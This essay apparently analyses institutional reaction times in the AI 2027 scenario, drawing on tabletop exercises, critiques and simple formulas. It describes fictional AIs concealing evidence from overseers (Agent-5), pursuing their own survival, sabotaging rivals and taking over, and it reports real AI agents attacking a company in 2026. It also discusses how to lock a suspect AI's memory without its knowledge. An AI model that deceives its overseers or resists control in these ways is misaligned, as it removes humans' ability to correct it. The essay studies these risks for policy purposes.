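Real organisations often make the important choice without noticing, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when its staff let the hacking test continue. A branching plot would be hard to build around a decision like that.

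### The likeliest next step

Asking at each step what would most likely happen next tends to make a chain of events too fast, because most delays are short but a few are very long.

Suppose government lawyers clear a plan in one week 40% of the time, in four weeks 30% of the time and in ten weeks the other 30%. The most likely delay is one week, but the average is 4.6 weeks. If a plan needs three such clearances in a row, a writer who picks the most likely delay each time will allow three weeks, while the average total is nearly 14. If the delays are independent, all three last one week only about 6% of the time. A frightened White House would hurry all its lawyers at once, so three short delays in a row might be more common, but the average total would stay the same.

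The method also leaves out bad luck. A writer called Yitzi answered *AI 2027* with a scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this could happen. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have an independent 30% chance, a story made of likely events would include none of them, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

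The authors' median forecast for advanced AI is therefore later than the date in their story. In MIRI's essay, Max Harms found the same gap on two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Their curves for the arrival of artificial general intelligence peaked around the end of 2027, but the median was in 2031. He calls the story "unrealistically smooth" and compares it to planning a bike shed by imagining that every stage goes well. He admits there is no neat solution, because adding a couple of strange, important events would make the story as a whole more realistic, but each particular event would probably be wrong.

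Surprises would also affect institutions directly. A war over Taiwan could take up all the president's attention, or give him emergency powers and a Congress willing to vote for almost anything. Leaving such events out of a story makes the AI arrive too early on average, but it is harder to say whether the government then reacts too quickly or too slowly.

The Centre for Future Generations drafted its scenarios using a systematic procedure, then revised them in structured sessions with independent experts, which shows that scenarios don't have to come from one group's guess at the next step. But its yearly storylines are too coarse to show whether input from outside experts would have slowed the events set in October 2027.

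### What the exercises can show

The AI Futures Project has run a role-playing exercise about advanced AI more than 30 times, and more than a dozen of those runs informed *AI 2027*. Between eight and fourteen people play for four hours. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The group chose that starting point partly because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely any earlier. The game therefore can't test the assumption that institutions react slowly in early 2027.

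In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing an AI across the table from people playing the president and chief of staff. One man played the entire AI safety community. A dice roll determined that the AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. If that means three months, each minute of conversation covered about three days.

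With a single player making a government's decisions, such a game leaves out much of what slows a real one down, such as lost memos, waits for legal advice and disagreements between departments. A player may still choose to do nothing, and the AI Futures Project says that governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. But people who spend an afternoon playing the president probably look for something to do.

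At this scale, all of October 2027 would take about ten minutes. The exercises could have suggested to Kokotajlo and his co-authors that a president might take over a company or bomb a data centre, but could hardly have shown them whether he would need a week or a month to do it. So the fast pace of October is mostly the authors' own estimate.

In two later games, the outcome depended heavily on what a government believed at the start. In one, the American government was unusually competent and afraid of AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other game, where China's government had those qualities instead. That game began about nine months before superintelligence, and China had too little leverage to get the United States to pause, although Kokotajlo thought it could have played more aggressively. In both games, one government was convinced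 of the danger from the start, so its recognition lag was zero.

Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the exercises end. The AI Futures Project's description uses only words like "sometimes" and "in a few cases", so readers can't tell whether a government that fails to react is a usual or a rare result.

#### Exercises with officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack through cars, drones, robots and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's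 control were behind the attack and are now taking over factories.

The players couldn't agree on a response until they knew who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise forces to stop it from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks, which they could hardly ask for while preparing to fight China.

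In every run the players also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they doubted that the government could do it. Nobody had a list of machines to unplug, a way to coordinate with the companies that owned them, or an existing plan. These gaps would lengthen the implementation lag even if the decision were quick.

Each exercise lasted only two hours, and the designers chose to reveal the attackers' identity after a week of scenario time. A week isn't absurdly fast, since OpenAI, which had its own agents' logs, took nine days in July 2026 to discover that they were attacking Hugging Face.

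RAND also held three sessions in Europe about a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, that criminals were using for cyberattacks. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that the players debated when the attacks stopped being a routine problem and became a national crisis. The government in the game had paid for the model's development, so acting against the developer meant admitting its own failure. The White House is in a similar position with OpenBrain because it has spent months protecting the company and relying on its work.

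### Secrecy and the public

Secrecy is the main reason institutions outside the White House do so little before October and so much during it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. AI companies probably won't release many new models during the intelligence explosion, so most people have nothing to react to until someone leaks the memo.

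Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks AI progress will slow down naturally as the technology spreads. He expects start-ups to become cautious suppliers to large companies and to need more of their computing power to serve customers, which leaves less for research. He also expects the public to push back. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept all this, but answer that in their story most of the development happens out of public view. Leicht had anticipated that reply and argued that investors and governments are gambling on predictions about AI, so they will want to see successful products before they commit more money and electricity.

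The authors respond that the explosion lasts only about a year and that private demonstrations will satisfy investors for that long. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion before it had made any product.

That example shows that investors will sometimes fund a company on a promise, but not that they would fund the world's largest data centres on the same terms. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it now has to account to a much wider group of investors. A listed company could still keep its best model to itself for a few months, and the scenario requires only about that long. But if Leicht is right about the longer run, more people will have used something close to Agent-4 before a crisis. They would start to react earlier, and less of the reaction would fall in a single month.

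### A sensible president

Harms finds the American government in *AI 2027* too sane. He has no idea what Donald Trump will do about AI, but strongly disagrees with a story in which the president listens to his advisers and decides not to harm a lucrative AI industry. He expects that by May 2027 the president will have heard the briefings but still won't really understand the situation. In a discussion of *AGI probably not 2027*, another critique, a commenter also found the executive branch's foresight implausible, but wondered whether anger about American tariffs was affecting that judgement.

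Kokotajlo and colleagues replied in April 2025 that the quality of the administration's policies varied wildly. They thought it could still take good advice on AI, because it had just stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China. That July, the administration said Nvidia could sell them again. The reversal supports Harms's view, since a policy that lasted three months is weak evidence that the administration governs consistently.

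An erratic president might shut down Agent-4 on the morning the newspaper comes out, or ignore it for a year because he is angry about something else. Harms's criticism is therefore a better reason to widen the range of possible reaction times than to lengthen them all. Harms finds parts of the October plot believable, including the Oversight Committee and control through defence contracts, but thinks bringing the companies together would take time.

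He is more sceptical of the slowdown ending. He argues that people's worries about misalignment depend heavily on their prior beliefs, and that leaders who have spent their lives managing people will ask for better supervision rather than a different kind of mind.

### Defences that stand still

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks why only the AI becomes more capable. In AI 2027's race ending, the leading AI gains godlike powers and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same story includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

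He describes what a society with that technology could do. Cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant testing by three and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Software developers could use AI to find security flaws before they release their code. People could ask a second AI, loyal to them, to check what the first one told them. He thinks politicians, officials and some company staff would most need this second check in a short crisis, and many of those he knows already consult several AIs.

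In the race ending, the committee never notices that Agent-5 is holding evidence back. It might have noticed if it had had an independent adviser.

Kokotajlo replies that nobody in the race ending has a loyal AI to consult. OpenBrain wrongly thinks it has solved alignment, and anyone who discovers a better method in 2028 is too late and may face sabotage. He also thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for defenders to overcome, and would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other. Tom Davidson, another researcher, disagrees in the comments. He suggests that an AI would need years to build the physical equipment for a takeover, so defenders six months behind might still succeed.

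Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doubted that people would build the defences. He wrote that even after COVID-19, society hadn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. President Trump had ordered a suspension of federal funding for the riskiest work two months earlier, in May 2025. But that order came five years after the pandemic began, so the example still supports Yudkowsky's view that governments prepare slowly.

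Kokotajlo concedes that reality would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the story, and says that he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep it simple and short. That pressure probably also affected how fast the institutions act, because delays such as a failed first vote, a lawsuit or a quarrel between two agencies would have made the story longer.

### Thriller or forecast

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks AI 2027 uses storytelling in place of evidence. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he complains that its authors move to a political scene when they can't explain how a new system works. Readers learn that the president and his advisers have seen Agent-3 and think artificial general intelligence is near, but not how OpenBrain built the system.

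If he is right, this would also tend to make the institutions in these stories react faster. A worried president shows the reader that the danger is real, but only if he appears soon after the danger does.

The authors say that Kokotajlo and three colleagues wrote the content, and Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. That makes it less likely that they invented whole events for effect, although Alexander's scenes could still lead readers to mistake a guess for knowledge. Kokotajlo told interviewer Jasmine Sun that most fiction, unlike a scenario forecast such as his, sets out to entertain or to prove a point.

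Marcus also calculates that if the story depends on eight independent conditions, including some very specific political choices, and each has a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. He chose the 5% himself, and the result depends heavily on it. At 80% each, the chance would be 17%. The conditions aren't independent either, since a government frightened enough to create a committee is more likely to use it. And a takeover doesn't need this exact sequence of events. His arithmetic is a good reason not to trust the October 2027 dates as a set, but it isn't much evidence about the danger itself. His technical doubts also look weaker after AI agents broke into a real company in 2026.

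#### Hopes and expectations in AI 2040

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project announced that its next scenario would be prescriptive. A consultant whom the group paid to criticise drafts of that scenario, *AI 2040*, has argued on the discussion site LessWrong that it is an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a set of recommendations. In the consultant's view, readers can't easily tell which parts the authors want, which they expect, and which they dislike but consider realistic.

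Alexander has said which parts of the story's beginning are wishes and which are predictions, but the later dates are harder to interpret. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. The consultant wanted a far slower handover, since ordinary people couldn't understand and consent to one so quickly, and advised the authors to remove every date after the treaty. These years may show what the authors hope for rather than how fast they expect the public to change its mind.

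The consultant also expects both governments to become cautious well before superintelligence because AI will upset politics at home, with Republicans fearing censorship, Democrats fearing technology billionaires, and China's leaders fearing instability. These reactions would begin years before any leaked memo. The consultant also criticized *AI 2027* for accepting a sudden leap in AI abilities too uncritically, when AI's effects on the world had so far lagged behind its test scores. Kokotajlo rejected this, saying that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted and that using AI to speed up AI research was itself an important effect.

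### Clear danger and unclear evidence

People can decide quickly in emergencies, as American officials did when they rescued AIG and when they grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash. If AI becomes as dangerous as *AI 2027* supposes, a government could plausibly act within weeks.

AI advisers could shorten the work before a decision by reading logs, running tests and drafting orders, but they can't do much about the time that people with opposing interests spend bargaining. They are also awkward to use when the question is whether the best AI can be trusted. RAND's players wanted the government to be able to analyse a rogue AI quickly, but noted that most people with the skills to do this work in the private sector. In October 2027, the White House would therefore have to ask OpenBrain to help investigate the company itself.

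The fast historical decisions also followed harm that nobody could deny. Agent-4 hasn't hurt anyone, and the evidence against it is disputable. Harms expects many alarms before a takeover, all so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them. The difference between OpenAI's behaviour in June and July 2026 supports him.

Uncertainty doesn't always cause delay. Smith and colleagues found that players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. These players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres. But they already had 26 deaths to respond to.

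Locking Agent-4's shared memory is a step of this kind, since it is useful whether or not the AI is misaligned and is much less disruptive than switching it off. A divided committee could plausibly agree to it within days, but carrying it out may be harder. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked Kokotajlo why Agent-4 wouldn't fight back, and Kokotajlo suggested that the committee might decide out of its sight and act before it could react. Wei Dai answered that someone would have to plan, code and test the lock while hiding the work from Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

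Agent-4's memory could be locked in October, but a shutdown in the same month is less plausible. The outside specialists would first have to build a convincing case from circumstantial evidence, and OpenBrain's leaders have good reason to want more tests. Without a visible disaster, the argument about switching Agent-4 off would probably last into the winter.

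## Which way each error pushes the outcome

If the argument about Agent-4 lasts into the winter, OpenBrain has to choose whether to keep the system running in the meantime. If it does, Agent-4 can finish designing its successor before anyone decides whether to trust it, but if OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off, DeepCent can catch up. A delay helps whichever side already has the arrangement it wants, so a story that gets an institution's speed wrong can make a takeover look too likely or too unlikely.

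A faster reaction doesn't always make the story safer, because many reactions speed up AI development. When the White House finally grasps the pace of AI research in August 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues have officials "focus entirely on winning the arms race". If those officials had understood the situation in February, they might have started racing six months sooner. China's decision in mid-2026 to merge its AI companies helps create the strong competitor that OpenBrain's leaders later give as their reason not to pause.

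A reaction can change the outcome only if it comes before the decision window closes, which in the race ending happens one to three months after the leak. A law that takes a year is already too late, so taking two years would make no difference. A committee that votes after 20 days still has time to stop Agent-4, as it would after 15, but the extra five days do harm if Agent-4 keeps working during them.

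### Research done during a debate

A simple formula gives the amount of research that AIs do while people are making up their minds:

research done while humans deliberate = progress multiplier × reaction time

Multiplying the reaction time by the AI research multiplier gives the time OpenBrain would have needed to do the same research without AI help. At September's multiplier of 50, a 14-day reaction allows 700 days of research, or about 1.9 years of algorithmic progress. A 90-day reaction allows 4,500 days, or about 12.3 years.

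| Reaction time | Multiplier of 3 (January 2027) | Multiplier of 25 (August) | Multiplier of 50 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days | 1.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 90 days | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 90 days | 270 days | 6.2 years | 12.3 years |

Less research would happen while a committee spent 90 days on a decision in January than while it spent 14 days on one in August. Reducing the multiplier can therefore help as much as hurrying the committee. The safety team wants OpenBrain to go back to Agent-3, which gave a multiplier of 25 in August. With Agent-3, the committee could take twice as long as with Agent-4 before the same amount of research was done.

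The multiplier of 50 is itself a bold guess. METR (2025) suggested that even a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress might mean AI was having "truly transformative effects" on research productivity. METR meant AI progress as a whole, and a threefold increase in that would correspond to a multiplier of five or six. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario, works out how AIs could in principle speed research up 2,500 times. They would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each one, avoid the bugs that waste half of them and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. Any one of these improvements would be remarkable, and a multiplier of 50 would require, for example, the first two together.

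The multiplier also changes during a long debate. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* gives multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 for the kinds of AI that appear in August, November and December 2027. If the multiplier stayed at 50 through September and October and then jumped to 250, the 90 days from 1 September would contain about 28 years of research, compared with 12.3 years if it stayed at 50 throughout.

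However, researchers may run out of improvements. If ordinary research would have exhausted them in five to ten years, AIs that made research 50 times faster would exhaust them in 37 to 73 days, and a debate that lasted longer would allow little further progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect Agent-4's methods to reach their limits soon. That may give the committee only a short pause, because Agent-5 is arguably built on new methods.

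The formula also leaves out computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed. Better algorithms make up only about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 50 speeds up overall progress by about 25 times. At that rate, AI advances during a 14-day debate by about as much as it would in one year at the normal pace, and during a 90-day debate by about six years' worth.

No one can say how much more dangerous a year of research makes an AI, either. The AI Futures Project estimated that people working without AI help would need 19 years to get from an AI that surpasses every human AI researcher to one that surpasses them vastly, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. If AI made the research 50 times faster throughout, that range would shrink to between 17 days and more than seven years. A two-week debate about Agent-4 would probably end before a much more capable successor arrived, but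 the range is too wide to say the same of a three-month debate.

### DeepCent's two months

If the committee stops all work with Agent-4 while it decides, the formula applies to the rival's research instead. In August, DeepCent's multiplier was 10 and OpenBrain's was 25. DeepCent is two months behind, so its multiplier might have reached 25 by October. At that rate, it would do about a year of research during a 14-day pause and about six years during a 90-day pause.

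The effect of a stop is simplest to measure in days of lead. OpenBrain is about 60 days ahead, so a complete stop of 14 days would use up roughly a quarter of its lead, and 30 days would use up half. After 90 days DeepCent would be a month ahead if it progressed as fast as OpenBrain had, though it might well take longer because it has half as much computing power. OpenBrain could stop for the 37 days that the Interim Committee's decision took in 1945 and still be ahead, but not for the 111 days that the review by OpenAI's safety committee took.

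OpenBrain would lose less of its lead if it used Agent-3 during the review. It would continue at about half speed, so a month of deliberation would shorten its lead by about 15 days.

This calculation probably overstates how much leaders would give up. Vice President JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he didn't know whether the American government could pause if an AI seemed to be getting out of control, because he worried that China would carry on. A president who thinks like this may refuse a two-week pause even with a two-month lead, since nobody can guarantee that two weeks will be enough.

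### Changing one event at a time

Each rerun below changes one event in *AI 2027* and otherwise stays as close to the plot as possible. The race ending here includes any outcome in which OpenBrain carries on with a system it can't trust, whether the committee votes for that in October 2027 or a slowdown collapses later. The confidence levels are rough judgements about the story and don't measure the chance of a real takeover.

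Suppose the *New York Times* holds its story about the memo for a year, a little less than it held the wiretapping story. By the time it comes out in autumn 2028, officials have been taking Agent-5's advice for months and almost always follow it. More importantly, there is no public anger in October 2027 to make two committee members change sides. The race ending becomes more likely, and this is the safest inference of the five. The White House was already nervous and might have tightened its control anyway, and OpenBrain's leaders were interested in the safety team's proposal. But neither had acted on these concerns before the leak. (The formula gives 50 years of research for a year's delay, but the researchers would surely have run out of improvements long before then.)

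The White House might instead need a law to create the Oversight Committee, perhaps because OpenBrain refuses to amend its contract. A law passed as quickly as the Patriot Act would come 45 days after the leak, between mid-November and mid-December. Agent-5 would already be at work or about to start, and it could shape the evidence the new members saw. A law that took as long as the Atomic Energy Act would come far too late. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's chief executive would decide what to do with Agent-4, and he wants to continue at almost full speed.

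Here too, the race ending becomes more likely, but this is less certain. The president could order a shutdown himself, as he does in the story about competing AIs. Congress might also create a tougher committee than the White House would, since many legislators call stopping AI their top priority and could keep OpenBrain's managers off the committee. If the law's supporters persuaded OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until the vote, the delay would favour caution.

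#### A blocked transfer of computing power

In the slowdown ending, a court might block the November order that moves rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain would then have 20% of the world total instead of 50%, and its advantage over DeepCent, which has 10%, would be two to one instead of five to one. The court couldn't change the committee's October vote, but it could make the slowdown harder to sustain.

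OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability by December. By February 2028 OpenBrain has edged ahead, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. To do this, it needs five times as much computing power as DeepCent and cyberattacks that slow DeepCent by 40%. With only twice as much computing power, OpenBrain might never get ahead, and its managers would be tempted to bring back Agent-4, which could reach a multiplier of 70, because the safer replacement starts at 20.

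There is also a good argument that the ruling would make the world safer. China considers war in December because it fears that America's lead in computing power will become insurmountable. In February the president tries to win outright instead of making a deal, and closer competition might have discouraged him. The American rivals would also keep their own projects, so they could check OpenBrain's claims, but they could also repeat its mistakes. Overall, the ruling probably makes the "race" ending somewhat more likely, but this is the least certain of the five inferences.

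#### A later merger in China

Beijing could merge its AI companies a year later than in the story, which would fit what outsiders could see by autumn 2026. DeepCent would then have less computing power and fewer of China's best researchers. In the story, it was about six months behind before the merger, and the theft of Agent-2 may have done more than the merger to narrow that gap. China would presumably still steal Agent-2. If DeepCent were four months behind in October 2027 instead of two, OpenBrain could stop for 90 days and still be a month ahead.

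A longer lead would make a pause less risky for the leader, which would weaken the main argument against pausing and make the race ending less likely. Confidence is low because a longer lead can also make the leader less willing to bargain. In November, the president turns down China's offer even though DeepCent has fallen further behind.

#### Earlier incidents

In *AI 2027* the leaked memo is the public's first clear sign that an AI might be escaping control. If smaller incidents had become public in October 2026, a year earlier, Congress would have had time to draft laws and companies would have had some practice in stopping tests. Newspaper readers might also have believed the memo sooner, because they would have seen it as the latest of several cases. Deliberation would have sacrificed much less progress, too. OpenBrain's AIs only about double its research speed in late 2026, so a 90-day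 debate then would have lost about half a year of progress.

Real incidents became public in July 2026, about 15 months before the fictional leak in AI 2027, which makes the story's race ending less likely (medium confidence). People might get used to alarms that end without disaster. In the race ending, they ignore warnings about Agent-5 partly because earlier fears of AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes never came true. An incident that did happen should be harder to dismiss. A bigger danger is that developers fix the visible faults and leave the misalignment, as OpenBrain does after the vote to continue. By December, the real incidents had led mainly to short pauses and unfinished bills.

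| Reaction | Story speed against history | Correction in the rerun | Effect on the race ending | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the memo | Near the fast end of past leaks | The newspaper waits a year | More likely | High |
| Creation of the Oversight Committee | Normal for a contract, faster than most laws | Congress has to pass a statute | More likely | Medium |
| Transfer of computing power | Faster than past takeovers, with no lawsuits | A court blocks it | Somewhat more likely | Low |
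| China's merger of its AI companies | Ahead of any public sign by autumn 2026 | It happens a year later | Less likely | Low |
| Public discovery of AI incidents | About 15 months later than in reality | Incidents become public a year before the leak | Less likely | Medium |

One correction can change how much another matters, so their effects don't simply add up. If incidents in 2026 led Congress to create an oversight body before the leak, the White House wouldn't need to ask for a statute in October 2027. If China merged its companies later, OpenBrain would need its rivals' computing power less, so a court that blocked the transfer would do less harm. But publishing the memo a year later could make all the other corrections irrelevant, because Agent-5 might be in control before the public knew there was anything to decide.

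### Fast decisions and good ones

The committee in the race ending acts in time and votes the wrong way. Someone could reasonably conclude that the direction of a decision matters more than its speed. Which matters more depends on which the institution is worse at:

chance of a timely slowdown = chance of deciding in time × chance that a timely decision is to slow down

Suppose the committee has a 90% chance of voting in time and, if it does, a 40% chance of choosing a slowdown. The chance of a timely slowdown is then 36%. If the committee were certain to vote in time, this would rise only to 40%, but raising its chance of choosing a slowdown to 60% would bring it to 54%. Now suppose a slow legislature has a 20% chance of acting in time and the same 40% chance of choosing a slowdown. Its chance of a timely slowdown is 8%. Perfect judgement would raise that to 20%, while perfect timing would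 raise it to 40%.

The Oversight Committee is more like the first case. It votes within the window in both endings, so its judgement is a bigger problem than its timing. Timing would matter more if the memo came out a year late or the committee needed a statute that was slow to pass.

The two chances also affect each other, because members can use extra time to get better evidence. In the slowdown ending, researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story, and this gives OpenBrain's leaders the evidence that the memo lacked. Even an excellent committee might have voted to continue if it had had to make a final decision on the first day.

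Members can get some of that time by starting with a step they can easily reverse, such as locking Agent-4's shared memory. If Agent-4 turned out harmless, OpenBrain would have lost some of its lead. If members trusted a misaligned Agent-4, the mistake might be impossible to correct after December. That is a strong reason for a cautious first step, but it won't persuade someone who thinks losing to China would be just as permanent.

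### Preparing before the crisis

IFP, an American think tank for innovation policy, wants the government to prepare for a slowdown before anyone knows whether one will be necessary. Its 2026 proposal responds to the letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated research. The government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

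A threshold based on research speed would help in *AI 2027*, because officials wouldn't have to prove that Agent-4 was misaligned. If the threshold were set at a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain would reach it in June 2027, about four months before the leak. But officials would need an honest figure from OpenBrain, which would have a strong incentive to understate it. IFP wants Congress to require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated research. It also recommends at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that officials can judge what companies tell them.

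Other preparations would shorten the implementation lag. IFP wants the government and industry to develop equipment for checking how others use AI chips, and to build a data centre where inspectors can test it. In the slowdown ending, such equipment might have allowed the treaty with China to come before July 2028, though it wouldn't have removed the political obstacles.

Governments can prepare powers for one purpose and use them for another. In *AI 2027* the president uses the August plan for rivals' computers to help OpenBrain win, but officials don't use the emergency shutdown system from the same month when the memo leaks. IFP asks policymakers not to create a regulatory system that others are likely to misuse, but it is hard to give a government the power to stop AI research without also giving it influence over who wins. IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking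 equipment, partly to give America more time to manage the risks. The president's refusal in November in *AI 2027* suggests he might use any extra time to stay ahead.

Preparation is easiest to justify while AI is speeding up research only a little. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models were on a faster trend. If Epoch AI is right, a delay of several months to write rules would do far less harm in 2026 than in the fictional autumn of 2027. Waiting could also produce worse rules. IFP fears that a frightened public would demand a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow useful applications as well as risky research.

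The group behind *AI 2027* wants to start even earlier and go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) says the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In *AI 2040*, governments agree on the delay before they lose control of any system, so they don't have to invent an oversight body in the month of a leak. Astral Codex Ten calls the plan a wish list. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.
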